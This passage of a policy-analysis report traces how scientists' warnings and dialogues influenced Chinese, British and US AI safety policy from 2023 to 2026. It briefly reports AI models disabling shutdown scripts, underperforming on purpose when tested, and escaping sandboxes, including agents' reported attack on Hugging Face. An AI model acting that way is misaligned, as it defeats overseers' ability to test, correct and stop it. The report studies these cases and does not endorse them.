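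The company commitments have a better-documented foreign source. At an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the domestic version seven months later. Singer and colleagues treat this as an international idea that spread into Chinese practice. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) says that CAICT drew widely on international initiatives and on what other economies had done. The idea spread through an identifiable contact, but one that governments and companies had arranged. Scientists may have contributed indirectly, because they had helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda of such summits.

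The internet regulator has also let outside experts explain its frameworks, sometimes in alarming terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called its shift towards human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. He said the framework aimed to protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability. His laboratory had co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue two months earlier. Such commentaries are written after the framework and do not show who wrote it, but the regulator is unlikely to publish a reading it finds embarrassing on its own website.

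Concern about catastrophe also spreads less directly, through scholars and journalists. Mainland media have summarised Western essays on AI safety in detail, and Chinese academics have used similar images of disaster. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, warns of an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident and recommends planning for worst cases. Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so people close to the party could discuss such a scenario openly. But he derives his warning from "bottom-line thinking", a familiar party expression for preparing for the worst, so it is hard to say how much he owed to foreign debate.

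Tsinghua scholars have sometimes credited international dialogues in their policy writing. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) state that their report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, is based on their talks in Munich in February with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals was a main subject of those talks, and the report on it was published a month later. This is direct evidence that a dialogue contributed to Chinese policy writing, but the report comes from a think tank, and there is no documented link from there to a ministry.

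### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the institution that Chinese IDAIS members can most plausibly claim as their own. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents, beginning with the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some leading Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart so that China could join international work on frontier risks.

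For several months there was little sign of a Chinese AI safety institute. In June 2024, the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the idea on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. Some people took the Third Plenum decision in July as a sign that the leadership might approve. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations describing a national network as roughly China's equivalent of a safety institute.

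CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, hosted by institutes led by Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, told foreign audiences that it was China's version of a safety institute and had government support. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups. Canada, France and India had set up their institutes similarly.

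Singer and colleagues judge that official backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The association's structure supports this view. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The association did not test models, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

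The Chinese government's wish to be represented abroad probably explains why CnAISDA exists, but the concerns of Yao, Xue and Zeng probably explain why it addresses catastrophic risk. CnAISDA's launch document called for red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, and a Chinese government that wanted only to be represented could have done the same. This difference is perhaps the best evidence that the scientists influenced what a Chinese institution does.

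These experts also held views that differed from those of their foreign colleagues. In an article about the launch, Fu argued that open-source models make problems easier to detect, and she directly challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly. Her position matched China's commercial interest, because Chinese companies are strong in open-source models.

CnAISDA has kept its links to the state but has not clearly gained new powers. At its session during the July 2025 World AI Conference, Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety, and the head of a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, gave a speech. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be behind CnAISDA. His speech is consistent with that suggestion but is far from proof of it.

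CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's planned international AI organisation would replace it as the main vehicle for safety diplomacy. That organisation, WAICO, began work in July 2026 with a programme centred on training and infrastructure for developing countries. Framework 3.0's principle on international cooperation mentions WAICO but not CnAISDA. If Beijing mainly wanted a seat in global forums, it now has one at an organisation that it leads and that has much less to do with catastrophe.

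### Testing Zhang's claim

Ya-Qin Zhang has reportedly said that governments, including China's, drew on the IDAIS statements. As a co-founder of the dialogues, he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in their being seen as influential. The best way to test the claim is to compare the red lines that the scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 with the frameworks that followed.

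| Beijing red line | Closest framework wording |
|---|---|
| AI that copies or improves itself autonomously | AI might replicate itself (1.0 and 2.0); AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement (3.0) |
| AI that seeks power | AI might seek external power (1.0 and 2.0) |
| AI that deceives its creators | Models may deceive testers and hide their real abilities (3.0) |
| AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction | Extremists may obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI (2.0) |
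| AI that autonomously carries out cyberattacks causing serious harm | Agents may decide to attack computer systems and do so by themselves (3.0) |

Every red line has some counterpart in the frameworks, and the first framework came out six months after senior Chinese officials heard the scientists present their list, so the subjects and dates are compatible with Zhang's claim. But these were already the standard worries in writing about AI risk. The scientists also wanted prohibitions, whereas the frameworks list risks and propose ways to manage them, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, or removing sensitive weapons data from training material. The closest the principles of version 3.0 come to a red line is a promise to study agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

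The warning about deceptive and self-replicating models that Wasil and Durgin quoted comes from the Chinese standards body that issues the frameworks, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 included the warning in requirements for generative AI services at the end of February 2024, about ten days before the Beijing dialogue, so the committee did not need the Beijing list to think of these dangers. It may have learned of them from the wider international debate, in which several people who later joined IDAIS had taken part.

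Sources mostly identify the framework's drafters by institution. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces the committee's English text, says that the first framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal of October 2023. For version 2.0, the committee worked with the national computer emergency response centre under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements included leading laboratories, universities, state-linked technical bodies, Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's technical centre. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part.

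Many of the Chinese IDAIS signatories work at institutions that the state regularly consults, so their colleagues probably took part in this work. But an institution's name in the acknowledgements would not show that anyone there had brought an IDAIS statement to a drafting meeting.

No Chinese policy document is publicly known to cite the dialogues. The preface to version 3.0 credits the regulator's guidance and the two earlier versions. The lack of citations counts only slightly against Zhang, because Chinese policy documents seldom name foreign sources. A proposal unique to IDAIS would be stronger evidence of their influence than a shared list of dangers. The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but none of the five governing principles in version 3.0 contains anything similar.

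Version 3.0 draws more on events than on scientists' warnings. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and escaped isolation to break into real systems. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, had also asked for particular vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them. Officials who read news of the attack had a reason to write this passage even if they had never heard of IDAIS.

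However, incidents do not explain the whole sequence. The power-seeking scenario of 2024 described something that nobody had observed, so it must have come from theory. Xi spoke on 17 July 2026, before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Experts are the most likely source of these ideas in both cases, but it is unclear which experts, or whether they had learned the ideas at a dialogue. Zhang's claim is plausible if it means that the statements were among many things that Chinese officials read or heard. There is no good evidence for the stronger claim that the government based its policy on the statements.

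### What the Chinese government puts first

The frameworks give development priority. The opening principles of version 3.0 list promoting AI innovation as the first task, followed by preventing and defusing risks. The document also counts foreign export controls that interrupt the supply of chips and software among the risks inherent in AI. This complaint about American trade policy comes a few pages after the passage on self-improvement, which a Western scientist might welcome.

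Analysts of Chinese policy mostly agree that Beijing gives AI's opportunities more weight than its risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that it does so "in both rhetoric and practice", and Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industrial policy, describes a government that mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy and the country's technological self-reliance. An article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, suggests similar priorities. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists the six dangers he named, which begin with hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours and include leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies and military change, but not machines that escape human control.

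Two contributors to the Asia Society report on the 2026 World AI Conference disagreed about how much had changed. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that safety still mostly meant information control. He found that leading Chinese laboratories treated safety as compliance and gave little attention to loss of control. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and reported a leading safety researcher's quip that they "could have been written by me". He thought China's growing safety community now deserved to be taken seriously.

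Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because Graylin was describing what regulators and companies do, while Triolo was describing what the leader said and which institutions were growing. Triolo noted that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, seems to have no legal power to demand access to another company's model before release. China has more people who can test for dangerous behaviour than it had in 2024, but apparently no official whose job is to stop a release based on their results.

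The Chinese state press was hostile when American executives called for slower AI development in September 2026. On 13 September the *Global Times* described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The next day *China Daily* called the statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering". These reactions appear in CNA's version of the Reuters report.

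On the same day, the standards committee released Framework 3.0, which warns about AI that improves itself. On 15 September Guo said that countries should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Beijing accepts that loss of control is possible and treats it as a reason for standards and international rules, but not as a reason to slow down, least of all on terms that its competitors have proposed. The Chinese scientists have mostly avoided this conflict, since the London statement that Yao and Zhang signed was mainly about criminals and terrorists.

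Sheehan and Singer think that version 2.0 of the framework was written mainly for officials and companies in China. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The first version had also already led to domestic standards, which would not have been needed if the document were only for show. The official English translations and the timing of version 3.0, days before talks between Xi and Donald Trump, give some support to the more cynical view that all the language about control is meant for foreigners.

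### How much influence the scientists had

The change in China is easier to establish than the part Chinese scientists played in it, and the influence of their foreign contacts is the hardest to establish.

| Grade | What changed in China | Part played by Chinese scientists | Part played by foreign contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Scientists concerned about catastrophe hold advisory posts | Strong | Moderate: officials met foreign scientists around the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues |
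| Adopted wording | Loss of control appears in all three frameworks and in a speech by Xi | Probable | Possible, but undocumented for IDAIS |
| New institutions | CnAISDA and the company safety commitments | Strong for CnAISDA | Clear as models, through foreign safety institutes and the Seoul commitments |
| Policy that costs the state something | Duties for developers of AI agents, with a mandatory standard in preparation | No clear case | No clear case |

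The strongest evidence of foreign influence is for the influence of other governments' institutions. Chinese experts could cite the British and American safety institutes and argue that China needed a counterpart, which appealed to officials whatever they thought about extinction. IDAIS statements offered no comparable advantage, because agreeing with them does not gain a government a seat in any international body. The dialogues may still have mattered by giving Yao, Xue and Zeng the standing abroad that made them natural leaders of CnAISDA. That influence would not show in the wording of a framework.

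The mandatory standard for AI agents could raise the fourth grade. If the final text makes companies withhold an agent that fails a test for deception or escape, China will have accepted a commercial cost to reduce the danger. If it requires only activity logs and user consent, developers will give up little. Chinese national standards normally list the people and organisations that drafted them, so readers should also be able to see whether any IDAIS signatory took part.

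## What changed in the United States and Britain

Britain is the most likely case of AI scientists' warnings helping to change a government's position. Chinese policy documents seldom name foreign sources, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak publicly named one of his. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of experts had signed in May. He also told people not to lose sleep over this risk, since some experts thought it would never happen.

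The quotation is almost as good as a drafter's note as evidence that the wording was adopted. It does not show who persuaded Sunak to take the sentence seriously, and not all of the sentence's signatories were scientists.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

The British government took up the risk of AI catastrophe within about three months of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. The letter, signed by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among others, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI", and at the start of May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of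 the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. All three executives signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety published six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

These dates rule out IDAIS as the origin of the summit, because its scientists first met there in October. The dates also make it hard to separate the scientists' influence from the companies'. Sunak's office used the word "existential" right after a meeting with executives, before the scientists' statement came out. But the executives were repeating an argument that some scientists had made for years, so how much credit each group gets depends partly on how far back a researcher traces the argument.

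In June Sunak appointed Hogarth to chair a government taskforce on frontier AI, and Matt Clifford, another investor, prepared the summit as the prime minister's representative. By September the taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, helped plan the taskforce's research.

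The government appointed Hogarth two months after his article appeared, so it knew his views. It may have chosen him because his argument had persuaded someone, or because it had already decided to lead on AI safety and needed a credible name. Sunak also had a national motive, since he said in June that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Notes from Sunak's meetings that April and May would help to settle whether the persuasion or the decision to lead came first.

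At Bletchley Park on 1 November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. Signing committed China to little, and its ambassador had already spoken at the United Nations about risks beyond human control. Sunak took a greater political risk, because members of his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss, objected to inviting China. He answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. No public record connects scientists with Chinese contacts to the invitation, though they would have agreed with it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed on testing models before release.

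| Possible link in Britain | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 extinction statement and Sunak's speech | He quoted it | Adopted wording |
| Company heads and Sunak | The meeting on 24 May and the official account of it | Access, and perhaps the first official use of "existential" |
| Bengio and Christiano and the taskforce | Seats on its advisory board | Access, though after Sunak had announced the summit |
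| IDAIS and the summit | The first dialogue came four months after the announcement | Rules out IDAIS as the origin |
| Chinese scientists and China's invitation | None in public | Nothing so far |

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which hired people from the laboratories and the wider safety field, including Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung. China Focus argues that Leung brought concepts, risk frameworks and professional relationships from cross-border research into government. This is plausible, but the evidence cited is public career records, which show where she worked but not which ideas the institute took from her.

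The institute has also survived a change of government, which is the usual test of whether a new body has become established. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The concern has lasted as well. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. He planned to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency.

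However, the institute can only test models that companies let it see, and most of those companies are American. In 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, treats this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Both accounts rely on *The Telegraph*. If *The Telegraph* is right, one government persuaded another directly, and scientists played a part only because they had helped build the institute that Britain was lobbying for.

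### What survived in Washington after January 2025

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of models that could threaten security included ones that might evade human control through deception, which is close to what the scientists had been warning about. Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei had testified to a Senate committee that July.

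Officials can also pick up concerns about AI from sources other than scientists. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI is the villain.

During the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced an American safety institute. In April 2024 Christiano, a scientist worried about catastrophe from AI, became its head of AI safety. Biden had also created a reporting rule by executive order, but Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

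| Arrangement from 2023–24 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report safety tests | Ended when Trump revoked the order |
| US AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| International network of safety institutes | Continued, but dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 |
| Support for international safety texts | The US did not sign the Paris summit declaration of February 2025 or endorse the 2026 safety report |
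| British AI Safety Institute, for comparison | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept testing models |

Biden's reporting rule was easy to remove because Congress had not put it into law, and it rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel alone. The American institute lost its name and much of its original purpose, but Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still gave the renamed centre the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The government therefore kept some of the experts' methods of testing for dangerous behaviour but dropped their language of shared danger.

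In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China Focus describes this, and China's support for multilateral oversight, as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. That seems fair for the United States, but China's position had changed much less, since it had already signed the Bletchley declaration and called for international safeguards in 2023.

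The American change fits Kalish's argument that great-power competition sidelined the experts. China Focus adds that think tanks focused on security and competition dominate advice to Congress, while the people who join dialogues with China work in largely separate professional circles. But Britain also worries about China and kept its institute, so rivalry alone can't explain the American outcome. The change of president and the weak legal form of Biden's policy also contributed.

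### The turn of 2026

The US government began to act on AI again in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says he acted "seemingly in reaction" to the models' cybersecurity risks.

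The attack then gave Congress a concrete case. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

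More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column critical of the laboratories, says the letter came before Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he called for slower gains in capability. Within days, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had backed him.

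Hinton briefed senators privately on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack, would also speak, and that nobody from the big AI companies was listed. Hinton told the senators they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the breach a "little Chernobyl".

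HuffPost Greece, citing NBC News, reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator at the briefing and that nobody kept a record of it. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, so the briefing missed most of the majority party. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing their leaders that week for a vote on their own AI bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress while Trump opposed regulation.

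On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

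The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of a new era. Scientists such as Hinton use "superintelligence" for the systems they fear people could not control, while the administration uses almost the same word to convey promise and rapid progress. A researcher who counted the term as wording adopted from the scientists would therefore mistake optimism for concern.

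In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies as the groups the force would consult, but not scientists. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and told companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules, but agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so it may be this administration's first document to deal with loss of control at any length. The force has until about 12 February 2027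 to finish its work.

The election of 3 November may matter more than the accord. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Members of both parties have founded an AI safety caucus in the House. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, to add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its own successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

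Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Wiblin, who advocates strong rules, notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. By 1 December 2026 none of these proposals had become law.

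### Scientists, companies or events

Events explain the timing of most of these changes. Sanders called the September briefing to discuss the attack involving OpenAI's agents, which is partly why Hinton got a hearing. Baker Botts links pressure from federal agencies, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies, to the same breaches. The June order came too early to be a response to the attack, but it was still a response to events if officials were reacting to what new models could do.

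The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days is also very little time to write a bill. It is more likely that Lieu and Moran already had the idea, perhaps even a draft, and that the attack gave them a reason to introduce it. Dated drafts would show whether that is right, and might show where they got the idea.

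Company influence best explains the form of the White House accord. Townhall says that industry had input into it, and the companies kept control of their timetables. Amodei's essay had proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories. Townhall says the accord requires this, but both law firms describe something closer to an ordinary audit of company controls. Nothing in the law firms' summaries would slow development, which the employees and Amodei had asked for. If company influence does explain the accord, the companies used it to get recognition for safety work without a binding limit.

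The scientists' specific demands, such as licensing and a legal compact, are mostly missing. In October 2026, roughly 400 scientists asked for an international body and an incident registry, but their letter came two weeks after the accord and can't have caused it. The task force had also begun telling companies to report incidents before the letter appeared.

Still, events don't fully explain the accord, which covers biological and chemical threats even though the summer's incidents involved hacking. Those threats must have come from an existing list of dangers, most likely the companies' own safety policies, which owe something to years of warnings by scientists. The scientists may therefore have influenced what officials feared when something went wrong, as ozone scientists had before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered.

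Scientists and companies are hard to treat as separate groups, because some of the 1,300 employees probably also belong to the community of scientists worried about catastrophe. If their letter led Amodei to write his essay, and the essay led the White House to act, then the scientists influenced policy through their employers. But Amodei had been warning of catastrophe for years and may already have been planning the essay.

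A few kinds of evidence would separate the three causes better than the public sequence does:

- Drafts of the accord, with the names of whoever supplied each clause. Text that matched a company's submission would favour the companies.
- White House memos from late July. If officials asked for options before any executive or scientist contacted them, events would look like the main cause.
- A policy that companies oppose and scientists have specifically requested, such as a mandatory delay before release. So far there isn't one.
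- What happens after a long period without incidents. Concern that rested only on events should fade.

Public opinion is another possible cause, and it complicates all of these tests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. Politicians who respond to these voters might pass safety rules without sharing the scientists' fears.

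### Whether Chinese scientists played a part

The clearest example of contact was a panel that Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined by video from China, and Tegmark and Krueger also spoke. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical method for doing so. Xue proposed "safe zones" where the United States and China could cooperate despite their rivalry.

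Sanders quoted Zeng's comparison of people to ants back to him and asked whether Andrew Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks. This shows that Chinese scientists' words had reached an American senator, but not that they had changed his mind, since he also cited Hinton and had presumably invited Zeng and Xue because he was already worried.

The rest of Washington was mostly hostile. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised the panel before it met. Fox News stressed Xue's links to a committee backed by China's science ministry, and a *Washington Post* editorial called such cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Sanders as breaking with both parties, which treated AI as a race between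 the two countries. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account from Xue's centre at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, stresses how closely the scholars agreed and leaves out the backlash.

American politicians therefore had a reason to avoid Chinese scientists, or at least avoid citing them. No Chinese expert was on the list for the September briefing. Two of the three speakers had Chinese contacts. Hinton had signed IDAIS statements and met officials in Shanghai, and Tegmark had spoken at a conference in Beijing. They could have told senators that serious people in China shared their fears, which might weaken the argument that any American restraint would give China the lead. Nobody outside the meeting can check whether they did, because there is no record of it. Hinton's reported remarks were about the breach and self-improving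 AI.

Domestic sources are enough to explain the concern in Washington. American models caused the incidents, American employees wrote the letter on pacing, and the senators who sought a vote in September had no visible connection to IDAIS or to Concordia AI. China appears in the debate mostly as a reason not to slow down, and Townhall praises the accord partly because it avoids a complete stop while China continues. The accord would probably have been much the same if Zeng and Xue had never joined that video call. The next Congress may be a little different, because Sanders is likely to chair a Senate committee from January and could invite them back.

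## Whether scientists' contacts prepared the official talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Chinese and Western experts had met before all three events, so they could have influenced them. Finding out whether they did requires looking at when the governments decided to talk and whom they sent.

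### The Geneva talks

At their summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi decided to hold government talks on AI. The IDAIS scientists had published their first statement at Ditchley Park about two weeks earlier, which left very little time for it to reach the two leaders and change the summit's agenda. The scientists didn't present their red lines to senior Chinese officials until March 2024, so that meeting could only have affected what the Chinese delegation said at the talks in Geneva.

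Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks in discussions with Xi Jinping in 2023. They count this as Track 2 diplomacy. If unofficial contact influenced the decision to hold talks, it more likely came through Kissinger than through IDAIS. But Kissinger had no scientific expertise in AI, and Chinese leaders listened to him because they had known him for half a century.

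Neither government put technical specialists in charge. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a technology director from the National Security Council and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The talks produced no concrete agreement, and the channel did not continue after the change of American president in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the reliance on generalists, because no institution running the talks had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. That can only be part of the explanation, because the new administration also dropped much of Biden's other AI policy.

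### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The IDAIS red lines are an unlikely source for the Lima nuclear agreement, because they covered AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction but not AI that decides when to launch them. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue is a more plausible source, because its teams had been discussing military AI since 2019. Siddiqui and colleagues write that Track 2 diplomacy "further advanced" official cooperation, including the nuclear agreement. But they give Kissinger's discussions and the IDAIS statements as examples, and don't trace the Lima wording to either. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS,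 so the claim is partly an organiser's view of its own work. A dated proposal from one of the unofficial teams, with an official's account of receiving it, would be much better evidence.

The American government already had this policy, so only China's agreement needs explaining. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The simplest explanation is that China agreed because American officials asked, though Chinese experts may have advised their government to accept.

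The agreement also concerns a different danger from the one that worries the scientists. Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but loss of control over AI could happen without anyone choosing to hand over a decision. A leader who expects AI always to follow instructions could still refuse to let it launch missiles, because software makes mistakes and few leaders want to give up that power. The rule would also cover a much simpler automatic system that might fire after a false radar signal. Both governments could keep the agreement while a laboratory in either country built an AI system that nobody could shut down.

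Both governments probably gave up little by making the agreement, since neither was publicly proposing to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is good evidence that both wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but weak evidence that they were worried about a catastrophe from AI itself.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

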